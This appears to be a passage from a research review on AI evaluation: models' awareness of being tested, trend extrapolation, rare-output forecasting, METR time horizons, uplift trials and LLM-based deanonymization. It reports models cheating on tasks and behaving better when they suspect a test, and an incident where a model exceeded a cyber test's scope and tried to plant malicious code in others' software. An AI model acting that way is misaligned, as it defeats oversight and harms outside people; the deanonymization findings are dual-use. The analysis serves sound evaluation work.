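That figure shows how often the possibility came up, whether or not it made a difference. Anthropic has another measure that comes closer to showing how often it did. In 43% of the transcripts from its own behavioural tests of the model, readings of internal activity linked a belief about being tested to something the model did. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) cites this figure and complains that Anthropic says almost nothing about how much behaviour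 changed, or in which direction.

Other experiments disagree on the direction. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task saying it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it, while an earlier version hardly changed (57% to 53%). This was a few days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the result holds up, tests that look like tests will make this model seem more honest than it is.

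*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), from OpenAI, compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. The gap ran in the other direction here, with all six doing worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for made a large one, and correct and incorrect descriptions moved the results in opposite directions. A model's mistaken guess about what the tester wants may therefore matter more than its suspicion that it is being tested.

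All of this evidence concerns how models choose to behave, and none of these experiments caught a model hiding a dangerous skill. For skills, the possible error is more one-sided, toward underestimating the model. Kapoor and colleagues told their App Store agent that it was being tested, reasoning that a model that completes a task has shown it can, whatever it believed at the time. A model that fails may lack the skill or may be hiding it. Testers can sometimes tell the difference by training the model further on correct answers, which should bring out an ability it was holding back. Barnett and Thiergart note that this doesn't work for skills beyond human ability, because nobody has the correct answers to train on.

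### A test has to be safe to run

More realistic tests would give the model fewer clues that it is being tested, but a test of something dangerous can only be so realistic, because testers have to make sure that nobody gets hurt, whatever the model does. Real use offers no such guarantee, so the test always differs from it in the respect that matters most. A capable model with bad aims could exploit this by behaving well whenever it might be in a test, and badly only when real harm was clearly possible. Testers can't measure the problem simply by comparing an obvious test with an imitation of real use, because the imitation has to be safe too.

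Making a test more realistic can put people outside it at risk. UK AISI's cybersecurity tests used to include live internet access as standard. In one of them, Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, it went beyond the scope of the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into software that other people maintained. Nobody was harmed, but UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says that test environments must prevent harm even when a model misbehaves. UK AISI no longer includes live internet access as standard, which makes its tests safer but less like real use.

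The incident also complicates the idea that a model behaves better when it suspects a test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the incident in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated, as it had in the original test. But it also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. A tester who dismissed the bad behaviour because the model "thought it was a simulation" would have been too generous to the model.

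The best reply to the safety argument is that safety requirements weaken tests of skill much less than tests of how a model will choose to behave. If an isolated copy of a program has the same flaw as the copy a hospital uses, a model that can exploit the flaw in the test can probably exploit it at the hospital too, provided nothing else protects the hospital's copy.

A model can behave differently in a test only if it can tell the test from real use, and today's models cannot always do so. Testers can try to measure how well a model spots a test and then remove the clues it relies on. UK AISI has built a tool for this that simulates realistic working environments. Developers can also compare test results with records of real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did, but only once a model is in use and only for situations that have already come up. How a model handles everyday warnings and restrictions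 is weak evidence about what it would do with a rare chance to cause a catastrophe.

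## How far can a fitted trend be trusted beyond the measured range?

Testers who can't test the real situation directly often measure smaller or earlier versions of it, plot the results and extend the line. The vertical axis usually shows a success rate or a score. The horizontal axis may show training compute (the computing power used to train a model), the model's release date, the number of attempts it gets, or the number of queries it handles in use. Researchers have plotted the recall of identification tools against pool size, persuasion against model size, and success on test networks against computing budget.

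The assumptions behind a forecast depend on what the trend is plotted against. If it is plotted against the number of attempts, the model already exists, so anyone with enough money can check the forecast by running more attempts. Extending a trend over release dates means predicting the capabilities of models that nobody has built. Those capabilities will depend on compute, training methods and investment, so the trend will bend if one of these stalls or speeds up. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that several measures of capability began rising faster in 2024, at about the time of the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Extending the earlier trend would have underestimated the later results. Epoch AI adds that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose answers are hard to check.

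### Straight lines and percentages

Amounts of compute and numbers of queries vary so widely that researchers usually plot them on a logarithmic scale, where each step is a tenfold increase. Extending a straight line on this scale is called log-linear extrapolation. If the vertical axis shows a percentage, the line must eventually predict an impossible value. Suppose a model solves 30% of a set of tasks with 10 units of compute, 50% with 100 units and 70% with 1,000. The line gains 20 points with every tenfold increase, so it passes 100% before it reaches 100,000 units.

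A logistic curve avoids this by applying the straight line to the odds of success:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × log(x)

Here p is the success rate, x is the amount of compute, and the analyst estimates a and b from the data. Each tenfold increase in x multiplies the odds of success by the same factor (7/3 in this example), so p can approach 0% or 100% but never reach either.

| Units of compute | Straight line | Logistic curve |
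|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −10% | 7% |
| 10 (measured) | 30% | 30% |
| 100 (measured) | 50% | 50% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 70% | 70% |
| 10,000 | 90% | 84% |
| 100,000 | 110% | 93% |

Both curves pass through all three measured points and differ only where nobody has measured, so the data give no reason to prefer one to the other.

For dangerous capabilities, the low end of the curve often matters more, and there a straight-line extrapolation is too low if the true curve is logistic. Starting from a success rate of 0.1%, the same logistic curve reaches 0.23% after one tenfold increase in compute, 0.54% after two, and 6.5% after five. A straight line through 0.23% and 0.54% would predict only 1.5% after five. The logistic curve can also mislead, because it eventually approaches 100%, while the true curve levels off lower if some of the tasks are impossible.

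A reader can ask the forecaster to hide the largest measurements, fit the curve to the rest and see whether it predicts them. Hiding points at random is an easier test, because the curve then mostly has to fill gaps. The forecaster should also try several kinds of curve and report how much their predictions differ. The forecast should reflect the uncertainty in the measurements, which matters more the further the forecast extends beyond the data. If the slope is 20 points per tenfold increase, give or take 5, the forecast is uncertain by 5 points after one tenfold increase beyond the data and by 20 points after four.

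### Forecasting rare outputs

The gap between test and use can be especially wide when a trend is plotted against the number of queries. A developer may try a thousand queries before releasing a model that will then receive billions a day. If none of the thousand produces a harmful output, the developer can use the rule of three to rule out only rates above about 0.3%. At that rate, a billion queries would produce three million harmful outputs.

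Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, learned more from the same thousand queries by estimating how likely each one was to produce a harmful output, rather than recording whether it did so in a single try. They call this likelihood the query's elicitation probability. A query that the model nearly always refuses may still get a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries. Most of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, so they forecast the highest elicitation probability in a much larger set of queries.

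The method comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. Under fairly general conditions, the upper tail of a distribution takes one of three shapes, whatever the rest of it looks like. Jones and colleagues assumed the shape known as Gumbel and proceeded as follows:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of every query in the test set.
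2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p and has no upper or lower limit.
3. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. With a Gumbel tail, the points lie close to a straight line.
4. Extend the line to find the score that only one query in n would exceed, where n is the number of queries expected in use.
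5. Convert that score back into a probability, p = exp(−exp(−ψ)), which always lies between 0 and 1.

This is still a straight-line extrapolation, but the quantity being extrapolated has no upper limit. Suppose the top 1% of test queries have elicitation probabilities of at least 1 in a million (10⁻⁶), and the top 0.1% of at least 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. On a Gumbel tail, it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in rarity, to 2.67 and then 1.78. The worst query among 100,000 would then have an elicitation probability of about 1 in 60. Extending the hundredfold rise instead would give 1 in 100 at the next step and certainty at the one after.

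The same tail gives the chance of at least one harmful output across all queries, which can be high even if no single query is likely to produce one. If 100,000 queries each have a 1 in 50,000 chance of getting a harmful answer, the chance that at least one does is 86%.

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from 100, 500 or 1,000 queries and compared them with results from sets of 10,000 to 90,000, in effect holding back the largest measurements. In most of these experiments they measured the probability that a model would produce one particular harmful answer, because calculating this takes little compute.

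The Gumbel method's forecasts of the worst query's elicitation probability were wrong by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A log-normal curve fitted to all the scores was wrong by a factor of about 250, and its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel method. About 72% of the Gumbel forecasts were within a factor of ten. If that figure and the average error describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. These large misses concerned tiny probabilities, since the average error was less than two percentage points. Mistaking one in a billion for one in a million matters a great deal to a developer who expects a billion queries, even though it makes no difference to someone who sends only one.

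In a smaller and more realistic experiment, researchers sampled full answers from the model Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a telltale keyword. Their forecasts were off by 17 percentage points on average. In 75% of cases, the forecasts were right about whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

Jones and colleagues tested forecasts over at most about three orders of magnitude, and suggest that reaching billions of queries would take "only slightly more extrapolation". This understates the distance, because going from a thousand queries to a billion is six orders of magnitude, twice the range they tested. When they used the method to choose between models for generating test queries, its forecasts were slightly too high, and the error grew over longer distances. Forecasts that are too high err on the side of caution, but nothing guarantees that they would stay too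 high over even longer distances.

The method also assumes that queries in use come from the same distribution as the test queries. Suppose one real query in 10,000 comes from somebody skilled at getting round a model's refusals. A test of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of including none of these. In that case its ten highest scores would all come from ordinary users, and a line that fitted them perfectly could still give the wrong forecast for a billion real queries, about 100,000 of which would come from the skilled group. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may adapt to the model and that users may find new uses for it. They suggest drawing test queries from past use and updating the forecast while the model is in service. The method is therefore more credible for predicting casual misuse of a model already in wide use than for predicting misuse by a determined attacker.

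### Time horizons

The best-known trend in AI testing plots models' 50% time horizons against their release dates. It comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time a human expert needs for tasks that the model is predicted to complete half the time. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can do, and the model usually finishes them much faster than a person would.

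METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It then has each model try every task several times and fits a logistic curve:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here t is the human time, α reflects the model's ability, and β shows how quickly its odds of success fall as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the t at which the right-hand side is zero.

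A time horizon expresses performance as a length of time, so it can keep doubling, whereas a success rate can't exceed 100%. METR found that exponential growth fitted models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did. It rejected a logistic trend, which levels off at a ceiling, because it had seen no slowdown and because small changes in the early data would give very different ceilings. This sensitivity is a good reason not to estimate a ceiling, but it doesn't show that no ceiling exists.

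In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported for METR that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Small differences in the doubling time soon become large differences in the forecast:

| Doubling time | Where it comes from | Horizon after one year | After two years |
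|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | January 2026 task set, models since 2024 | about 460 hours | about 8,000 hours |
| 3.6 months | November 2026 estimate | about 270 hours | about 2,700 hours |
| 131 days | January 2026 task set, models since 2023 | about 190 hours | about 1,300 hours |
| 165 days | Original task set, models since 2023 | about 125 hours | about 580 hours |
| 7 months | Original task set, models since 2019 | about 90 hours | about 290 hours |

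A full-time job takes about 2,000 hours a year, so the two-year forecasts range from less than two months of full-time work to four years. The rows for 131 and 165 days cover much the same models. METR (2026) explained in January that the difference came mainly from adding, removing and correcting tasks. These changes raised the estimated horizon of GPT-5 by 55% and lowered that of one version of GPT-4 by 57%. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that it thought would take eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest.

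In an independent analysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) estimated how uncertainty in the human times affects the results. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the current pace, that would make a forecast about four months early or late. An error in the doubling time would matter more because it compounds. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR introduced such an error, because it may have recruited stronger people for the harder tasks.

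In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) compared how well different curves predicted data held back from the fitting. A more flexible curve did better than METR's formula, which assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. The flexible curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, meaning that a half-hour task was hardly harder for AI than a two-minute one. A model whose horizon rose from 3 to 30 minutes had therefore improved much less than one whose horizon rose from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both rises are tenfold. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the overall exponential growth, but the scale may have other flat stretches, or steep ones, among the long tasks where METR has the fewest human completion times.

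Forecasters have erred in both directions. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a forecaster who now works at METR wrote that their January 2026 predictions for software engineering already seemed much too conservative a month later.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues the reverse, using data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, Naam estimates that METR-style horizons are 33 times as long as those for real work at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. However, the METR-style figures are reconstructed from a different index, and 80% is a strict threshold for real work because some requests may be impossible. If 15% are impossible, an agent has to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, and if 25% are impossible, it can't reach 80%.

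A comparison at a success rate near 50% is fairer. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. This suggests a horizon of around three hours, about a ninth of METR's 27 hours. If both horizons doubled every 3.6 months, the horizon on real work would be about 11 months behind the benchmark horizon. Naam thinks the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted. Four months of data from one company is weak evidence for a trend, but the gap itself is large enough to take seriously.

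### What would a 27-hour horizon mean for an attack?

METR's tasks are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so the 27 hours is not a time horizon for cyberattacks. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with different horizons, and it expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. The horizon for attacks could be well above or below 27 hours.

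Even if the horizon were 27 hours, a 50% success rate would not mark the point at which AI becomes dangerous. Suppose the odds of success halve each time a task doubles in length. A model with a 27-hour horizon would then succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 7 hours, but an attacker who couldn't risk a mistake, and so needed 99% reliability, could use it only on tasks of up to about 16 minutes. On a 270-hour task, the same model would succeed about 9% of the time. If a criminal used it on 30 targets of that difficulty and the attempts were independent, the chance of breaking into at least one would be about 94%.

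Repeated attempts at the same task may not be independent. On tasks of about its own horizon length, GPT-5 always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Trying the same target again would help an attacker only with the mixed third.

METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Finding a working exploit for a copy of a program fits that description, but staying unnoticed on a network for a month or deciding which of a million stolen files matters does not. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when their work was scored as a whole instead of by an automatic check. In the November update, METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains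 Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The horizon may also look longer than it should because the professionals who provided the human times came to each task with little background. Someone who already knew the system would probably have been faster.

### Can benchmark scores predict uplift?

A time horizon describes what a model can do alone, but someone worried about biological weapons needs to know how much the model helps a person. Vaccaro and colleagues propose a regression that would estimate this from benchmark scores. The proposal is sensible because human trials take months and new models are released faster than that, but there are hardly any trials to fit the regression to.

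Their review lists nine public evaluations of whether AI helps people with harmful tasks. Four give no figure for uplift. The other five yield nine ratios of performance with AI to performance without it, from 0.94 to 2.5, on tasks ranging from planning an attack to reconstructing a virus. Data are public for only one of the nine evaluations. Where the review gives sample sizes, they are often tiny, with 8 people per group in one trial and 10 in another.

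The uplift measurements that the regression would use are noisy. Anthropic twice measured how much Claude 3.7 Sonnet helped people draft plans for acquiring biological weapons. The uplift ratio was 2.1 and statistically significant the first time, but 1.5 and not significant the second. The model's benchmark scores were the same in both trials, so the regression would have to predict the same uplift for both. Yet the two ratios differ by 0.6, nearly as much as those for Claude Sonnet 4 (1.7) and the more capable Claude Opus 4 (2.5).

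The most encouraging data come from the virus task, where the uplift ratio rose from 1.32 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 1.82 with Opus 4 and 1.97 with Opus 4.5. But an analyst who held out the newest result to test a forecast would have only two points left, and a straight line fits any two points perfectly.

Benchmark scores stop at 100%, so the uplift predicted from them has a ceiling that more trials would not remove. Once models score close to 100% on every benchmark in the regression, it will predict almost no increase in uplift for the next model, however much better that model is. The regression also can't use trials in which nobody in the control group succeeds, because the uplift ratio is then infinite. An analyst could avoid both problems by predicting the odds of success with AI from an unbounded measure such as the time horizon, but would still need human trials to fit the new formula.

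The trials also have to use safe stand-ins for the target tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest accepting a stand-in if uplift on it correlates at 0.25 or more with uplift on the target task. A correlation of 0.25 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in uplift, so a forecast that relied on such a stand-in would be little better than a guess.

Cheaper trials might help. In a pilot run by two researchers, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a program for training AI run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The pilot measured how much more one model helps than another, which is what a regression across models has to predict, but it could not measure uplift over ordinary tools because no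 group worked without AI. Researchers could repeat the trial with each new model, leave the latest result out of the fit, and check whether benchmark scores predict it.

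## Can AI identify anonymous people among millions of candidates?

Many people post online under pseudonyms and rely on nobody having the time to work out who they are. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models remove that protection by doing the work cheaply. The largest test searched for matches among 89,000 accounts. From the results, the researchers projected that their method would still identify about 27% of people from a pool of 100 million candidates. They also reported that, even if only one query in 10,000 had a match, the method would find at least 9% of those matches, with 90% of its answers correct.

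The projection to a larger pool is rough but defensible. The claim about rare matches goes far beyond what the data can show.

### Making tests with known answers

The method has four stages. A language model summarises what an account reveals about its owner. Software compares that summary with those of all the candidates and shortlists the most similar. Language models then examine the shortlist and either name someone or abstain. Finally, the method ranks the answers by confidence, so an attacker can act on only the surest ones.

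A guess about a truly anonymous account is hard to check, so Lermen and colleagues used accounts whose owners they already knew. They found 987 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, whose accounts linked to their LinkedIn profiles. A language model removed names, links and other direct identifiers from the Hacker News accounts. The task was to find a person's Hacker News account from their LinkedIn profile.

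In two further tests, they split Reddit users' accounts in half and tried to match the halves. One test separated what users wrote in the largest film forum from what they wrote in five smaller ones, and the other separated older comments from newer ones, with a gap of a year between them.

| Test | Candidates | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn to Hacker News | 89,000 | 54.2% | 45.1% |
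| Reddit film discussions | 9,781 | 8.5% | 2.8% |
| Reddit accounts split by date | 10,000 | 67.3% | 38.4% |

Language models made a large difference. An older method that did not use them, adapted from a 2008 attack on anonymised Netflix ratings, had a recall of 0.2% or less at 99% precision in all three tests.

The recall figures at 99% precision depend on very few mistakes. A recall of 45.1% means 445 correct answers, which allows only four wrong ones. Elsewhere in the paper, Lermen and colleagues give a recall of 33.0% for the same precision and pool size. This gap is unsurprising because one or two extra mistakes can move the cut-off.

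The two Reddit tests had almost the same number of candidates, yet recall at 90% precision was eight times as high in one as in the other. Much of the difference probably comes from how much the accounts revealed. The film test used only opinions about films, and for about half the users, only one film appeared in both halves of their account. Recall was 3.1% for those users, but 48.1% for users with ten or more films in common. Extending these results to "the average internet user" therefore requires considering how much that user writes, as well as how many other users there are.

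### From 89,000 candidates to 100 million

To see how recall changes with pool size, Lermen and colleagues reran the LinkedIn test on random subsets of the Hacker News accounts. At 90% precision, recall was 68.3% with 1,000 candidates and 55.2% with 89,000. They fitted a straight line to the results for six pool sizes:

recall (%) = 98.35 − 8.88 × log₁₀(N)

Here N is the number of candidates. Each tenfold increase in N lowers the estimate by about nine percentage points, so the line gives 45% at a million candidates and 27% at 100 million. A logistic curve fitted to the same six data points gives 39% to 42% at a million and 19% to 23% at 100 million, depending on the fitting method. The choice of curve therefore changes the estimates but not the overall conclusion.

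When the straight line is fitted only to pools of up to 10,000 candidates, it also predicts recall at 89,000 fairly well, giving about 53% against the measured 55.2%. A logistic curve fitted to the same points predicts 46% to 49%. This is some evidence for the line, but the check extrapolates by less than one order of magnitude, and 100 million is three orders of magnitude beyond the largest pool.

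The same approach gives a misleading result for a simpler version of the attack, which skips the detailed comparison by language models. Lermen and colleagues project zero recall at 10 million candidates, because their fitted line falls below zero at about 7 million and they report negative values as zero. Actual recall would probably level off above zero, because a few people reveal something that applies to nobody else.

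Recall fell faster on the Reddit accounts split by date. It was 67.3% with 10,000 candidates, and extrapolating the fitted line gives about 35% at a million. The fit used only three pool sizes, and Lermen and colleagues describe it as coarse.

A larger pool may also contain different kinds of people. The small pools in these tests were random samples of the large one, so they had the same mix of programmers and technology enthusiasts. A pool of 100 million would have to include many other kinds of people. Most would be easy to rule out when looking for a software engineer in Portland, so the projection would underestimate how often AI succeeds. The extra accounts might also be less active, and if the target's account were among them, the projection would overestimate how often AI succeeds.

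The same test would probably give higher recall today, because newer models are more capable than those Lermen and colleagues used, such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro.

In all of these runs, the person's account was in the pool. The projection of 45% at a million candidates therefore applies only if the person is among the million. An investigator often doesn't know whether the target has an account on the site.

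### What if only one query in 10,000 has a match?

Lermen and colleagues did consider this problem, using the Reddit accounts split by date. They ran 5,000 queries that had a match among the 10,000 candidates and another 5,000 that had none. They then calculated what precision would be for any mixture of the two:

precision = (π × TPR) / (π × TPR + π × FMR + (1 − π) × FPIR)

- π is the share of queries that have a match.
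- TPR is the recall.
- FMR, the false match rate, is the share of matchable queries for which the system names the wrong person.
- FPIR is the false positive identification rate, the share of unmatchable queries for which it names anyone.

This is Bayes' rule with an extra term for wrong answers about people who do have a match. For the reported result, π is 0.0001, TPR is 0.09 and precision is 0.9. Correct identifications make up 0.0001 × 0.09 of all queries, or nine in a million. For 90% of answers to be correct, there can be only one wrong answer per million queries. The false positive identification rate must therefore be about one in a million or lower.

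A test with 5,000 unmatchable queries can't measure a rate that low. If the system had named someone for just one of them, the rate would have been 0.02% and precision about 4%. The reported 90% precision is possible only if there were no such errors. The last term of the formula is then zero, π cancels out, and the calculated precision is the same however rare matches are. The formula would have given the same 9% recall for one match in a billion. When the observed error rate is zero, the formula must show recall levelling off as matches become rarer, a result Lermen and colleagues call surprising.

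By the rule of three, no errors in 5,000 queries is consistent with a false positive identification rate of up to 0.06%. At that rate, precision would be about 1.5%, so about one in 67 of the system's identifications would be correct. This calculation does not appear in the paper, but it uses only the paper's formula and number of queries.

The upper limit is pessimistic. For a more central estimate, suppose the cut-off is just above the highest-scoring false match in the test, roughly where someone trying to maximise recall would put it. A new unmatchable query then has a 1 in 5,001 chance of scoring higher than all 5,000 in the test, which is again about 0.02%.

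| Share of queries with a match | Precision if FPIR is 1 in a million | Precision if FPIR is 0.02% | Precision if FPIR is 0.06% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | over 99.9% | 98% | 94% |
| 1 in 100 | 99.9% | 82% | 60% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99% | 31% | 13% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 4% | 1.5% |

All the figures assume a recall of 9% and leave out the false match rate; including it would lower them a little. The true rate could still be one in a million, but showing that would take about three million unmatchable queries. An attacker can be fairly confident in the answers whichever column is right if they have good reason to expect a match, but not if they are searching through accounts that mostly have no match.

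Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates vary a lot when matches are rare. They also didn't run this analysis on their strongest attack, because that attack ranks the queries against one another, so the analysis would have needed many expensive reruns.

They also did not vary pool size and match rarity together. The larger pools always contained a match, and the analysis of rare matches used only 10,000 candidates. A pool of a million would probably raise the false positive identification rate (FPIR), but a larger pool is also more likely to contain the target, which raises π. No published result shows which effect would outweigh the other if the search covered all of LinkedIn instead of one company's staff.

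### Do false positive rates carry over to real accounts?

People who link their Hacker News account to LinkedIn make little effort to stay anonymous. Lermen and colleagues accept that recall may be lower for more cautious people, but they argue that the rate of wrong guesses should still apply to them. A cautious person's account reveals less, so a well-calibrated system should abstain more often, and there is no obvious reason it would name the wrong person more often.

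This is plausible for an account that reveals almost nothing, but it doesn't follow that a guess is likely to be correct whatever the setting, as Lermen and colleagues conclude. At 90% precision in the LinkedIn test, the system named the right person for about 54% of queries and the wrong person for about 6%. If it found only 5% of more careful users and still named the wrong person for 6%, precision would be 45%. At the stricter cut-off, where wrong answers were about 0.5% of queries, the same fall in recall would still leave precision at about 92%. The argument is therefore much stronger for an attacker who accepts only the most certain answers.

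Their other experiments give a little evidence about whether the rate of wrong guesses stays the same. They gave an AI agent with web search a description of a person, based on that person's posts, and asked it to find out who it was, which cost $1 to $4 per person. For 338 Hacker News users, the agent found the right person 226 times and named the wrong one 25 times, a precision of 90%. For 25 Reddit users from academic forums, it got 13 right and 5 wrong. For 36 Reddit users who had asked for career advice, it got 9 right and 1 wrong. Wrong answers made up 7%, 20% and 3% of queries. These results don't suggest a constant rate, although the Reddit samples are small and the agent had no adjustable cut-off.

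The abstract of *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* published by the machine-learning conference ICLR describes the agent's task as "fully open-world". The agent searched the open web without a list of candidates, but every Hacker News user in the test had a LinkedIn profile, so there was always a right answer to find.

Misleading details can also make a system wrong about a detailed account. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, replaced identifying facts in interview transcripts with plausible false ones. This halved the average accuracy of the models they tested, but several models dismissed the contradictions as transcription errors. Dismissing them helps an attacker who has found the right person, but if the person is wrong, the contradictions would be the best reason to abstain.

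Confidence scores also need checking for each model. In Wen and Li's six strongest setups with web search, keeping only the high-confidence answers raised precision from 18–45% to 89–97%. But the answers that Gemini 3.1 Pro rated "High", its second-highest confidence level, were right only 44% of the time. The tests also included only people described on a public web page.

*Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (Pham, Sheils and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI company could recognise customers who sent messages through a service that hides their identity, and included users with no match. In a dataset of conversations with coding agents, the system could identify 50% to 75% of about 30 known users from at least one conversation. In a much larger set of ordinary chats, with 500 to 1,500 known users, it could identify at most about 10%. At the cut-off used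 for both results, it also wrongly recognised 10% of the users with no match.

If known and unknown users were equally common in the larger set, the company would wrongly flag at least as many strangers as customers it correctly named. Matching these chats was harder than matching whole accounts, because half the chats had 45 words or fewer and the attack compared numerical summaries without having a language model examine the shortlist. Still, a false positive rate of 10% is 100,000 times as high as one in a million.

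### The Anthropic interviews

The best evidence about people who were really anonymous comes from a dataset that Anthropic released in December 2025. It contains interviews in which an AI model asked 1,250 people, including 125 scientists, how they used AI at work. Anthropic had removed some identifying details. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, used widely available models with web search to link 6 of 24 interviews with scientists to specific research, which revealed the authors and in some cases the interviewee.

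Lermen and colleagues ran their own agent on 33 scientists who had talked about their past research. They judged that it had correctly identified nine and named the wrong person for two, and it refused or abstained for the other 22. This is a recall of 27%, but the 33 were chosen because they had said something an agent could look up. The nine are 7% of all 125 scientists. Wen and Li then examined all 1,250 interviews, including those with people in creative and other jobs, and verified 43 matches, or 3.4%.

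All three percentages are reasonable answers to different questions. The 27% is the relevant figure for a scientist who has just described an unusual project to an interviewer. An organisation deciding whether to publish a thousand interviews needs the overall number, and 43 people is a lot if somebody could lose their job over an interview. Nobody outside Anthropic has a list of the correct identities, so the researchers had to judge each match from public evidence. They may have accepted some wrong matches, and they can't count the people they missed.

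Because the real interviews had no known answers, Wen and Li created 822 artificial ones based on real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit. The best models identified about 48% of them, 14 times the share verified in the real interviews. Wen and Li built each artificial interview around facts from the person's web pages, so the test measured how well models identify people who can be found online. The difference therefore doesn't mean that the test exaggerated the models' skill 14-fold.

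Another set of experiments has a similar gap between closed and open tests. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, gave GPT-5 a few slightly altered film ratings and asked it to pick out, from 1,000 Netflix users, the person who had made them. The 1,000 users always included exactly one correct match. GPT-5 succeeded 99% of the time with eight ratings and 79% with two.

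Ko and colleagues then gave search histories that the internet company AOL had released in 2006 to a different agent, which had web access but no list of candidates. They chose 40 histories that repeatedly mentioned the same places, jobs or interests, and confirmed ten identities. They also selected 30 conversations that seemed relevant to privacy out of 1,916 ChatGPT sessions, and the agent identified one person. They could confirm that answer only because the sessions came from a group of at most 12 people they knew. They point out that such case studies show that identification happens but not how often.

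The same distinction matters in a current European dispute. In July 2026 the European Commission specified how Google must anonymise search data before sharing it with competing search engines. *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset Anonymised* (2026) reports a low yield from an attempt to identify people with rare characteristics using such data and public information. It warns that a more focused attack might do better and that the results may not apply to other groups of people. *Anonymous in Name Only* (2026) argues that the Commission's measures don't make the data anonymous and meet none of the European Data Protection Board's criteria. Both papers could be right, because a low yield is good evidence against mass identification by that method but can't show that nobody in the data is identifiable.

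### Recognising an author without a list

Researchers could identify anonymous authors among many candidates by their writing style long before language models could. *On the Feasibility of Internet-Scale Author Identification* (Narayanan et al., 2012) matched anonymous blog posts to their authors among 100,000 blogs. The software picked the right author about 20% of the time. When it was allowed to abstain, over 80% of its guesses were right, but it found only about half as many authors. However, the true author was always among the candidates, and the software needed other writing by each of them.

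Modest skill can look impressive when there are few candidates. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026) tested whether models could identify the author of a scientific text from only five candidates. At one confidence setting, the models narrowed the five to about two on average, and the true author was among those left in 52% to 54% of cases. Choosing two of the five at random would have kept the true author 40% of the time.

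Newer models can sometimes name an author without a list of candidates or web search. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested this on reviews written for ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference. The reviews had never been public, so the models could not have memorised them. On a sample of 2,000 reviews, Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer 55% of the time. When Desai and colleagues gave it a list of 3,672 reviewers and said that the author was on it, accuracy rose to 76%. Some reviewers had asked not to be listed, so the highest possible score was 84%.

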